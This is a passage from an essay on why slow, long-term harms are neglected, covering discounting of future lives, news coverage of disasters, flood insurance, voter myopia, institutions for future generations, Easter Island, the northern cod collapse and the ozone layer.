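Those answers imply a yearly discount rate of about 7.4 percent over 25 years and 3.9 percent over 100, so the rate falls with distance, as in hyperbolic discounting. Both rates are much higher than those used in official practice. Britain's old Green Book used 1.5 percent for health, on the grounds that growing wealth doesn't make health less valuable. One life today equals 4.4 lives in 100 years at a constant 1.5 percent, and 1.6 lives at 0.5 percent, the Treasury's rate for pure time preference alone.

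These answers may reflect more than pure time preference, so they don't necessarily show that the public gives future people very little weight. Respondents may have made assumptions about things the question left open. Someone might expect doctors in 100 years to save those people anyway, or doubt that a programme could keep its promise for so long. Either belief would be a reason to save lives now, even for someone who thinks future lives matter just as much.

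In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick examined how much the wording of a question affects the weight people give to future lives. He asked people to compare present and future lives in several ways, and their answers ranged from steep discounting to hardly any. When he asked them to compare one death from pollution next year with one in 100 years, most said the two were equally bad.

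In the direct question both deaths happen, so people don't have to judge whether a programme will work. But the question may also prompt them to give the answer that sounds fair. A choice between programmes is more like the decisions that governments face, but the answers depend on people's guesses about medicine and politics as well as on how they value lives. Frederick's results therefore don't prove that people value present and future lives equally, but they make it unsafe to quote the figure of 45 to one as the public's view. They also create a problem for the democratic defence of discounting, because a government that wants to follow its citizens' preferences would get a different rate from each question.

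### Whether distant harms feel unreal

When asked, people might value future lives as much as present ones and still find the future ones hard to picture. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed an explanation called construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space, social connection or likelihood. Someone who imagines locking a door tomorrow may think of putting a key in the lock, but someone who imagines locking it next year may think of keeping the house safe.

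The theory could predict either neglect of distant harms or concern about them. A flood in 2090 may move people less if they think of it as "climate impacts" and cannot picture a flooded kitchen. But thinking abstractly can also make people focus more on principles, such as not leaving a mess for others, and less on the inconvenience of acting on them.

The evidence for the theory has weakened, though some of it has held up. In a large experiment with an analysis plan registered in advance, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) found that people who thought about a day one year away had a slightly stronger preference for abstract descriptions of actions than people who thought about the next day. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed earlier experiments, correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and concluded that researchers had substantially overestimated both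 the size of the effects and the evidence for them. A small difference in how people describe everyday actions is a weak basis for explaining how societies treat the next century.

Most people think climate change is happening now and affects places near them, although it is the usual example of a harm that feels remote. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reported this in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), after reviewing opinion polls from many countries. They also reviewed attempts to make climate change feel closer, and these did not reliably lead people to do more about it.

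Most of these polls did not ask about the effects of climate change in 2100, and someone can believe that it has begun and still give those effects too little weight. But a campaign to persuade people that climate change is already here would tell most of them something they already believe. If they still do little, the reason may be that acting is expensive, that they doubt others will join in, or that politicians expect voters to judge them on the next few years.

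## Why known slow problems still lose out in the news and in politics

Suppose hydrologists have measured an aquifer for forty years, published its decline and convinced the people living above it. The trend is now clear despite noise in the data, and anyone can look up past water levels. The wells may still run dry, because residents have other things to think about and somebody has to give up water or money now so that others will have water later.

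### Gilbert's four features

The best-known account of which threats get attention comes from Daniel Gilbert, and Olson borrowed it. In a talk on the subtitling site Amara, Gilbert says people respond to threats that are "intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous". He thinks terrorism has all four features and global warming has none.

He had made the argument earlier in a newspaper essay, which he republished in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). People are social animals, he wrote, so they pay close attention to what others intend. Moral outrage moves them to act, but no society has moral rules about the chemistry of the atmosphere. The ability to dodge immediate threats has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, he argued, while the ability to plan ahead has had only a few million. Slow changes can also go completely unnoticed. He suggested that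 nobody would hear the difference if a refrigerator's hum rose in pitch over several weeks.

Gilbert wrote the essay after an editor asked him why people weren't more alarmed about the climate, and he recalled that the answers came to him quickly. He argued from examples and cited no experiments. Other research supports parts of his argument. For example, Simons and colleagues found that people often miss gradual changes in a picture. But this research doesn't show that these four features determine which threats alarm the public.

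Comparing terrorism with global warming can't show which of the four features matters, because the two threats differ in all of them. A proper test would describe one threat, such as poison in a town's water, to different people in 16 versions, one for each combination of features present or absent. *Credible Threat*, a survey study from 2020, came closer than most research by asking the same questions about the coronavirus and climate change. People saw the two risks as similar in many ways, and those who felt more threatened by either one were more willing to have the government pay for research on it. But the question about how soon the consequences would come fitted poorly with the others, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

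Some evidence suggests that a threat doesn't need all four features to get attention. Reporters rush to cover earthquakes, which are nobody's fault. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,103 American adults in which 64 percent called the federal budget deficit a very big problem for the country. Fewer than 40 percent said the same of either international or domestic terrorism. Gilbert's account would suggest the opposite order. The survey isn't a clean test, because respondents may have meant only that terrorists had not attacked lately, and one large attack could quickly reverse the order.

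### Which disasters make the news

News organisations favour some disasters over others. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, matched 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002 with the evening broadcasts of the main American networks. The networks covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic disasters, but less than 5 percent of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. After adjusting for the country, the date, and the numbers of people killed and affected, they estimated that for every person who dies in a volcanic disaster, 38,920 people must die in a food shortage to give it the same chance of coverage.

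That number is much less precise than it looks. In this kind of model, the chance of coverage rises with the logarithm of the number of deaths, so the ratio is

exp(gap / β)

Here the gap is the difference in the chance of coverage between a volcanic disaster and a food shortage with the same death toll, and β is how much that chance rises with each unit of the logarithm of the death toll. Small errors in β change the ratio greatly. It would be about 6,700 if β were a fifth larger and about 550,000 if β were a fifth smaller. The data also contain only 38 food shortages. The average volcanic disaster killed 853 people, so a food shortage would have to kill 33 million to match it, which is about 25 times the toll of the deadliest disaster in the sample. The estimate does establish that the kind of disaster affects coverage a great deal and that extra deaths affect it rather little.

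The method may also make slow disasters look more neglected than they were. In their main measure, Eisensee and Strömberg counted a disaster as covered only if a story appeared between two days before its recorded start and 40 days after. A famine that the networks first reported in its third month would count as not covered.

Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 123 countries. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign outlets published 7.4 percent more about the affected country. The increase was 2.9 percent after transport accidents and other technological disasters, 2.1 percent after wildfires and 1.3 percent after storms. They found no reliable increase for droughts, extreme temperatures or floods. A three-day window is a poor test for droughts, which have no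 obvious first day. But floods can arrive in hours, so speed can't be all that editors look for. Fetzer and Garg point to dramatic pictures, and they found that coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people.

News coverage affects which disaster victims get help. Two storms of similar size struck India, one in 1998 and one in 1999. American networks reported the first, and its victims received American relief. The second struck on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta, and its victims received neither coverage nor relief. To check that this was more than a coincidence, Eisensee and Strömberg looked at disasters during the Olympic Games, which fill the news but don't change how badly people abroad need help. They found that a disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

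The American government still sent relief to a larger share of the droughts in the data (30 percent) than of the earthquakes (21 percent), even though earthquakes got more coverage. Droughts killed far more people on average, and officials evidently had ways of learning about them other than the evening news.

### Insurance after a flood

Attention also fades after the event that attracted it. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) studied flood insurance in the United States, where homeowners decide each year whether to buy it. After a large flood, the share of homeowners with insurance in the flooded communities rose by up to 9 percent, then declined steadily until, after nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect any effect. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with one that did, the share rose a third as much.

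The price of insurance hardly changed after a flood, and most places had decades of flood records, so people learned little from a new flood that they couldn't have known already. Suppose a river has flooded in five of the past 50 years. A homeowner who uses the whole record puts the yearly risk at 10 percent, and another flood raises the estimate to 6 in 51, or 12 percent. A homeowner who uses only the past ten years, with one flood, also starts at 10 percent but jumps to 2 in 11, or 18 percent. The second homeowner's estimate will fall again once those floods are more than ten years old.

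The same rise and fall in insurance could occur without homeowners forgetting the flood, if new residents judge the risk only by what has happened since they arrived. That would be a form of generational amnesia, caused by people moving in. Gallagher found that insurance returned to its old level faster in growing communities, which fits this explanation. But his records covered whole communities, so he couldn't see whether the people who dropped their policies had lived through the flood.

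Later estimates also show a rise in flood insurance after floods, but they differ on how long it lasts. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, found a 7 percent increase that was gone after five years. Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, studied one large storm and found that the increase disappeared after three years inside the official flood zone but persisted just outside it. People outside the zone may have had more to learn, because the official maps had suggested they were fairly safe.

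Gallagher's results suggest a cheap remedy, which is to sell policies that last several years or renew automatically, so that people who buy after a flood stay insured. But he cautions that some buyers may not have needed the cover. Most homeowners pay 30 to 40 percent more for insurance than their expected losses, and those in communities that escaped the flood bought more of it whether or not their flood history resembled that of the flooded place.

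### The finite pool of worry

A slow problem can lose attention when something more urgent turns up, even if it is still just as serious. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test of this idea because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within weeks.

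People talked less about the climate during the pandemic. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 percent. Extra tweets about the pandemic could explain part of that fall, but even if they had made up a third of all tweets, they would have lowered the share only to 0.097 percent.

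Concern held up much better. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a strict lockdown. Three of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. A third of the original sample did not answer the second survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in climate change.

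A person could worry less about climate change and still believe it is serious. Two other studies measured worry itself. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as worry about COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Among nearly 8,000 people in Norway, Gregersen and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, found a small but significant fall in climate worry, mainly in those born before 1980.

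Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023. The people most affected by the war were also the most worried about harm from extreme weather linked to climate change, though war might be expected to crowd out other worries more completely than a pandemic. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly worried, compared with 44 percent of those least affected and 40 percent of the group in between, so worry did not rise steadily with the effects of war. The question covered only the next three years, not the distant future, and some people may be more inclined than others to give high answers to both questions. Without a survey from before the invasion, the results cannot show whether the war changed anyone's worry.

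Most of this evidence favours what Sisco and colleagues call a finite pool of attention. That is still a problem for slow harms, because a parliament has limited time and tends to spend it on what people are talking about. Jarić (2023), writing about conservation, treats short-lived public attention as something to plan for, partly by making the best use of its brief peaks. Campaigners for a new reservoir, for example, could have the plans and costings ready before the next drought.

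### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Politicians who want to prevent disasters face a further difficulty if voters give them no credit for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, made no difference to the party's vote on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage.

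Several things may explain why voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness. Relief mostly reaches people as individual payments, while preparedness pays for things a whole county shares. Television shows relief efforts but not sound levees. By the time a levee holds back a flood, the president who funded it may have left office, and residents still can't see the damage it prevented. Voters may also care little about the future.

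Only the last of these reasons involves giving later harms too little weight, and the size of the return makes it a poor explanation. Healy and Malhotra estimate that more than $7 of the $15 comes within a single election cycle. Someone who cared only about the next four years would still gain an average of $7 for every $1 spent. More likely, voters don't know about the spending or can't tell what it achieved.

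Surveys support that reading. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness got roughly 3 percent of the total. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) also found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. State legislators were open to spending on either but more willing to pay for relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

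These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people may favour preparation when given the choice in a survey but never think of it when they vote. The results suggest that a politician who spends on prevention risks indifference more than anger. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), a backlash is unlikely if the project isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid.

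People seem to learn less about prevention from living through a disaster than one might expect. Gilbert told Spokane Public Radio that the people now "up in arms" about climate change are those it already harms, as his theory predicts. But Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had suffered more from disasters did not want to spend more on preparing for them, whether the harm was measured by their own reports or by county damage records. The most patient respondents wanted to spend more, by about two percentage points.

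Information had a larger effect. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparedness than those who had not, a modest increase for such a dramatic example. On a separate question, more than 30 percent opposed or were indifferent to a dam that would cost $2 million and prevent $20 million of flood damage. Strong environmentalists gave more to preparedness in general but were no more supportive of the dam than people with little interest in the environment. Bechtel and Mannino suggest that these environmentalists may have been thinking of the dam's effects on wildlife and the landscape, which could lead even someone who takes floods seriously to oppose it.

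### Leaving half for the next group

Floods hit the same voters repeatedly, but many slow harms fall on people who can't vote yet. In *Cooperating with the future*, Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues (2014) used a game to test whether people will give up money for those who come after them. Each group of five players, called a generation, received a pool of 100 units worth real money, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Later groups had no way to reward or punish earlier ones.

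When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most took no more than their sustainable share of 10 units, but a minority took far more, and even one such player can be enough. If four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is destroyed.

In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal, the middle one of the five. These groups consistently kept the pool going. If two-thirds of people are willing to take only 10, all five members will be willing in 13 percent of groups, or (2/3)^5, but at least three, enough to set the median, will be willing in 79 percent. A vote can therefore save the pool in most groups without changing anyone's mind. The voting groups did better than this rough calculation suggests. Hauser and colleagues think that voting also reassured players who were willing to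 hold back only if others did.

Voting failed when it bound only some of the players. This matters for harms such as climate change, because a national vote binds one country and leaves the others free to emit as much as they like. The game also made protecting the future easier than it is in real life, because the players knew exactly how much they could take. If nobody knew whether the limit was 40 units or 60, a player who wanted more could sincerely argue that 60 was safe.

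Still, these players understood the harm, and most took less for themselves to spare strangers from it. The pool ran out in the individual version because it wasn't enough for most of the group to hold back. An observer who saw only the empty pool might have concluded that people don't care about future generations.

### Creeping crises

Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard study this kind of failure from the perspective of governments. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020), they define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across borders. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and authorities respond only partly or inadequately. The smaller events could be local outbreaks before a pandemic, near misses at a power station or, with AI, incidents during testing.

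Officials who know about a slow problem may not treat it as a crisis, partly because there is no set point at which a decline in soil or in working antibiotics becomes an emergency, whereas a burst dam immediately triggers emergency procedures. The threat may also cross boundaries between ministries or countries, so that each office handles its own part and none is responsible for the whole. A small event can prompt a flurry of activity, but officials then return to their usual work while the underlying problem keeps growing.

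However, the concept is as circular as Olson's Slow Problems when used as evidence that governments neglect slow threats, because a threat that the authorities had handled well would not meet the definition. It also doesn't distinguish officials who don't see a threat from those who see it but would lose an election by acting on it, since both leave much the same record.

### When those who pay are not those who gain

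Suppose a town's water mains will start to fail in ten years. Replacing them now would cost each household $2,000 and, starting in ten years, save it $300 a year for 30 years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, those savings are worth about $4,400 today, so the work is worth doing. But a family that plans to leave in eight years would pay $2,000 and save nothing. If most households expect to leave before the savings begin, they may vote the plan down even if they fully understand the problem. Future residents would gain from the plan, but they can't vote in the town yet.

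A leaflet about corrosion would not change this result, but a different way of paying might. The town could borrow the money at 3 percent and start repaying it in the eleventh year, when the savings begin. Whoever lived in each house then would pay about $137 a year and save $300, and families who had already left would pay nothing. Buyers could have a similar effect if they inspected the pipes and offered more for houses on streets with new ones. Countries' interests can sometimes line up too, as they partly did in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

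But when a government borrows to pay for things people use today, later taxpayers have to repay the debt without getting the benefit. This makes the American budget deficit a useful test of whether slow problems persist because people are unaware of them. The debt builds up over decades, people disagree about who is to blame, and the government has run a deficit every year since 2002.

The public is well aware of the deficit. Gracia and Shepard report that the share of Americans who call it a very big problem rose by seven points between February 2025 and April 2026. By then, 66 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans held that view.

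Concern about the debt doesn't depend only on its size. In May 2024, under a Democratic president, 71 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats called the deficit a very big problem. Under a Republican president, the Democratic figure nearly doubled and the Republican one fell by nine points. People in both parties seem to worry more about the deficit when the other party holds the presidency, though some of the change may reflect new budgets.

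Self-interest doesn't explain the answers well either. Younger people will pay taxes for longer, but only 54 percent of adults under 30 saw the deficit as a very big problem, compared with 71 percent of those aged 65 and over. Older people may remember smaller deficits, or they may fear for their pensions.

The survey did not cover what people would give up to reduce the deficit, and they are likely to disagree about that. Suppose a third of voters would accept only higher taxes, a third only lower pensions and a third only a smaller army. Every plan would lose by two to one, even though all the voters want a smaller deficit. There is also a case for some borrowing, since a railway may serve people for a century and it is fair for later users to help pay for it. A persistent deficit may therefore come from deadlock or deliberate choice, and better graphs of the debt would not resolve either.

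### Representing people who can't vote yet

Several countries have tried to give future people a representative. In Japan, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested the idea in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). They had groups choose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the next group. Only 28 percent of ordinary groups chose to leave more, compared with 60 percent of groups in which one member was asked to speak for future generations.

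That is a large difference for such a simple change, but the stakes were small and participants could have guessed from their role what the researchers hoped to see. A trial in the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, was closer to real politics. Residents met in 2015 to plan for 2060, with two groups speaking as people of today and two as people living in 2060. When the groups negotiated a joint plan, more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the groups speaking for 2060, according to Keishiro Hara and colleagues (2019). Four groups are too few to show how other towns would respond, and agreeing on a plan is easier than paying for it.

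Permanent institutions face that test every year. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its members study and report on long-term trends but do not normally draft laws, so the committee can inform the government without obstructing it. Israel created a stronger post in 2001, a parliamentary commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine a bill before it went to a vote. Parliament did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate commissioner for future generations in 2008 and folded the post into the general ombudsman's office a few years later.

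Both parliaments could abolish the office as easily as they had created it, though two cases can't establish a rule. A commissioner who can delay a popular project gives the current majority a reason to abolish the office. Making that harder would protect the office, but it would also give more power to someone whom voters can't remove and who has to guess what people in 2100 will want.

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. They must also respond publicly to recommendations from a commissioner. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cited both the cost and the environmental damage. The road would have cost well over £1 billion, so he might have cancelled it even without a commissioner.

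## Slow environmental decline: Easter Island, northern cod and the ozone layer

The people of Easter Island left no account that anyone can now read of why they cleared their forest, so later writers have had to guess. The most famous guess is that the trees disappeared too slowly for anyone to object.

### Easter Island's last palm

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is a 64-square-mile Pacific island 1,400 miles from the nearest inhabited island. Palm forest covered most of it when Polynesian settlers arrived, but Dutch sailors who landed in 1722 found hardly any trees. In *Easter's End*, Diamond (1995) argued that the islanders had cut down the forest to clear land for gardens, build canoes and move their giant stone statues, and that famine, war and cannibalism followed.

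Diamond thought the islanders could easily have missed the loss of their forest. New trees grew on abandoned gardens while people cleared woods elsewhere, so one year looked much like the next, and only old people remembered a thicker forest. Palms had lost their economic importance long before the last ones were cut. "No one would have noticed the felling of the last small palm," he wrote. On this account, the islanders' failure to notice would be a case of creeping normality caused by generational amnesia.

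But Diamond also suggested that carvers, officials and chiefs whose jobs depended on the felling would have overruled anyone who objected, which implies that some islanders noticed the loss. Nine years later, in *Twilight at Easter*, Diamond (2004) wondered how the islanders could have been foolish enough to clear the whole forest, since he thought they must have seen what would follow. He offered two explanations, that people didn't notice and that they noticed but didn't stop, and he had no testimony from the islanders to help him choose between them.

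The first explanation is harder to believe if we estimate how much forest one person would have seen disappear. Suppose the forest shrank by a constant percentage each year until 1 percent of it was left after 400 years. The yearly loss would be about 1.1 percent, well below Rejeski's threshold, but a person would see 37 percent of the forest disappear over 40 years of adult life. The island is small enough to cross on foot in a day, so older adults could hardly have missed that the forest was shrinking, though young people might not have known how much there had once been.

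The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo reject most of Diamond's account. In 2006 they dated the first settlement to about 1200, three or four centuries later than the usual date, which leaves less time for a huge population to grow and crash before Europeans came. Hunt also argued that people were not the only cause of the forest's destruction. The settlers' canoes brought Polynesian rats, which had few predators and plenty of palm nuts to eat. Many of the nutshells archaeologists have dug up have tooth marks.

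If rats ate most of the nuts, mature palms would have stood for decades with few young ones to replace them. The forest could have looked healthy to islanders when it was already dying out, and sparing the last big trees might not have saved it. Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork, however, who found burnt palm stumps across the island, give rats a smaller role and mainly blame felling and fire.

Whatever killed the trees, little evidence remains that the population collapsed before European contact. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) examined the genomes of 15 islanders who lived before the disasters of the 1860s. When a population crashes, the survivors' descendants have more recent ancestors in common, so they share longer identical stretches of DNA. The genomes showed no sign of the crash that deforestation was supposed to have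 caused in the 1600s. Fifteen people is a small sample, but each inherited DNA from many ancestors. This method could still miss a mild or brief decline.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) reached a similar result from radiocarbon dates, which are more numerous for periods when more people left remains. The researchers fitted four models of population growth, with and without effects from forest loss and climate, and none supported a collapse before Europeans arrived. They had too few dates to tell whether losing the forest had slowed growth. Hunt and Lipo co-wrote this study, but a separate team did the genome work.

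The islanders' numbers did collapse in the 1860s, but the collapse was sudden and had outside causes. Slave raiders from Peru carried off perhaps 1,500 people, and smallpox killed many others. By 1877 about 110 islanders were left.

Easter Island still lost nearly all its trees, and with them the timber for ocean-going canoes. The loss was large and lasting, and people caused at least part of it. They may have failed to notice it, failed to agree on a limit on cutting, or decided that they needed gardens more than palms. Nobody can tell which, so the example isn't useful evidence that people overlook slow harm.

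### Measuring northern cod

Nobody recorded the number of palms on Easter Island. Fisheries scientists estimated the number of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador every year, but their estimates were far too high.

Northern cod once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell through the 1970s, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Canadians noticed the decline and blamed foreign trawlers. In 1977 Canada extended its control of fishing to 200 miles from shore, which covered most of the stock, and then set quotas meant to let the fleet catch a little under a fifth of the fish each year. Government scientists expected the stock to grow quickly, and fishing companies invested accordingly.

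To estimate the stock, the scientists recorded the ages of the fish in the catch and worked backwards. If boats had landed a million cod born in 1970, there must once have been a million alive, plus those that had died of other causes. This method works well for a generation that is mostly dead. For fish still in the sea, the scientists also needed the results of a research ship that trawled at randomly chosen spots each autumn and the commercial trawlers' catch per hour. The survey results varied widely from year to year, while the commercial catch rates were steadier and more encouraging.

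Trawler captains don't fish at random, though. They go where the cod gather, and when cod become scarce they may still gather in dense shoals. Fisheries scientists often describe the effect with a formula:

U = qN^β

U is the catch per hour, N is the number of fish and q is the efficiency of the boats. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock, and if β is below 1, it falls more slowly. Suppose β is 0.5 and the stock halves in ten years. The catch per hour would fall by only 29 percent, or not at all if better sonar and nets made the boats 3.5 percent more efficient each year. Scientists who relied on the catch rate would then report a stable stock, while a fixed quota that had once taken a fifth of the fish would be taking two-fifths.

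Inshore fishermen fished near the coast with small boats, traps and nets, and waited for the cod to come in each summer, so they couldn't follow the remaining shoals out to sea. Their catches fell in the early 1980s while the trawlers did well. The inshore fishermen's association hired three biologists at Memorial University in Newfoundland, Derek Keats, Donald Steele and John Green, who concluded in 1986 that the government was overestimating the stock. George Winters, a government scientist, argued much the same in an internal paper that year.

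Officials had some reasons not to be convinced. Cod tend to avoid very cold water, so a cold spell near the coast could also explain poor inshore catches. The 1986 survey gave an unusually high estimate. A review group that the government appointed in 1987 accepted that earlier assessments had been too optimistic but thought the stock was still growing. The inshore fishermen also competed with the trawlers for the same cod, so it was easy to attribute their complaints to self-interest.

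By early 1989 the government's own scientists had more data and had changed their minds. They found that the fleet had been taking at least twice the intended share, and they advised cutting that year's quota from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000, but the minister set it at 235,000. An independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, also called for much lighter fishing, but the quota for 1990 was still just under 200,000 tonnes. In July 1992, after a survey found far fewer fish, the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs.

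Failure to notice the decline seems to have been the smallest part of the problem, since the inshore fishermen saw it and hired scientists to prove it. Until 1988 the main problem was measurement. Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire warned in their 1996 review of the collapse that using commercial catch rates to track a stock carries a major risk of overestimating it. From 1989 the main problem was politics, because ministers had much better advice but set a quota 88 percent above the recommended level. This doesn't necessarily mean they cared little about the future. A cut of more than half would have closed fish plants in a province with few other jobs, and the scientists advising it had recently been forecasting growth.

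The final collapse may not have been slow, either. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now estimates that the stock recovered through the 1980s, plunged in the early 1990s and reached its lowest point in 1995. Natural mortality, the rate at which cod die of causes other than fishing, rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. Even with no fishing, about 67 percent of the older cod would survive a year at a rate of 0.4, and about 8 percent at a rate of 2.5 (the share that survives at a rate M is e^(−M)). The sea was extremely cold, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

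Fishing may have caused some of those deaths, because cod that crews threw back dead and never reported can look like natural deaths in such a model. If most of the deaths were natural, following the 1989 advice would have left more cod alive but might not have prevented a collapse.

### Cod since the moratorium

The government announced a two-year closure but kept the moratorium until 2024, allowing limited inshore fishing in most years. The spawning stock grew from an estimated 338,000 tonnes at the start of 2024 to 542,000 at the start of 2026. It is now the world's largest cod spawning stock, according to ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium*. For the 2025–26 season the government authorised a total catch of 42,867 tonnes, about 5 percent of the 1968 peak. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates a 36 percent chance that the stock will shrink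 by 2029 if that limit stays the same, and a 53 percent chance if it doubles.

The department now classes the stock as "healthy", with 70 percent probability, and the fishing union FFAW-Unifor welcomed the result in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). Part of the improvement comes from a lower standard, because the department defines "healthy" relative to the stock size that would allow the largest sustainable catch, and it has revised that size downwards. It acknowledges that the stock's apparent status has improved with each assessment "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone".

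Oceana Canada, a conservation group, goes further in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery*, denying that the amount of cod has meaningfully increased. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of 60 percent in two years, even allowing for wide margins of error. The complaint about the label "healthy" is fairer. If the sea can no longer support as many cod as it once did, a lower standard may be sensible for setting quotas, but someone who reads only the label may take a depleted sea as normal. The baseline has shifted even though the scientists have catch records going back to 1954.

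### The ozone layer before and after the hole

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Manufacturers liked CFCs for spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the gases are stable and hardly toxic. But a stable gas lasts long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks it apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

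Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The predicted harm was both slow and distant. Nobody could yet measure any ozone loss, because the theory implied that the loss so far was smaller than natural variation. Even so, the World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025), and many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays. In 1978 the American government banned most of these sprays, even though they had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use.

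Governments did little more for several years. World production of CFCs rose again in the 1980s as manufacturers used more of them in refrigeration, foam and electronics. The US National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, which gave people a scientific reason to worry less.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Forecasters had not expected this because their models left out reactions on cloud particles in the very cold air over Antarctica. An American satellite had measured the same low values, but NASA's software flagged them as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out.

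| Date | Evidence of harm | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | A forecast, with no measured loss | The United States and a few other countries moved to ban most CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | A milder forecast | Signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts |
| September 1987 | A hole over Antarctica, with its cause still in dispute | Adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 |
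| June 1990 | Proof that chlorine caused the hole, and measured losses over northern countries | Agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, with ten more years for poorer countries |

A forecast was therefore enough to produce national bans on the uses that were easiest to give up, but not international cuts. It is less clear how much the ozone hole contributed to the 1987 agreement. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators had deliberately set the hole aside because nobody had explained it. DuPont, the largest producer, had also supported international limits in 1986. But the same governments had failed to agree on any cuts in early 1985, and by 1987 their voters had seen pictures of the hole on television.

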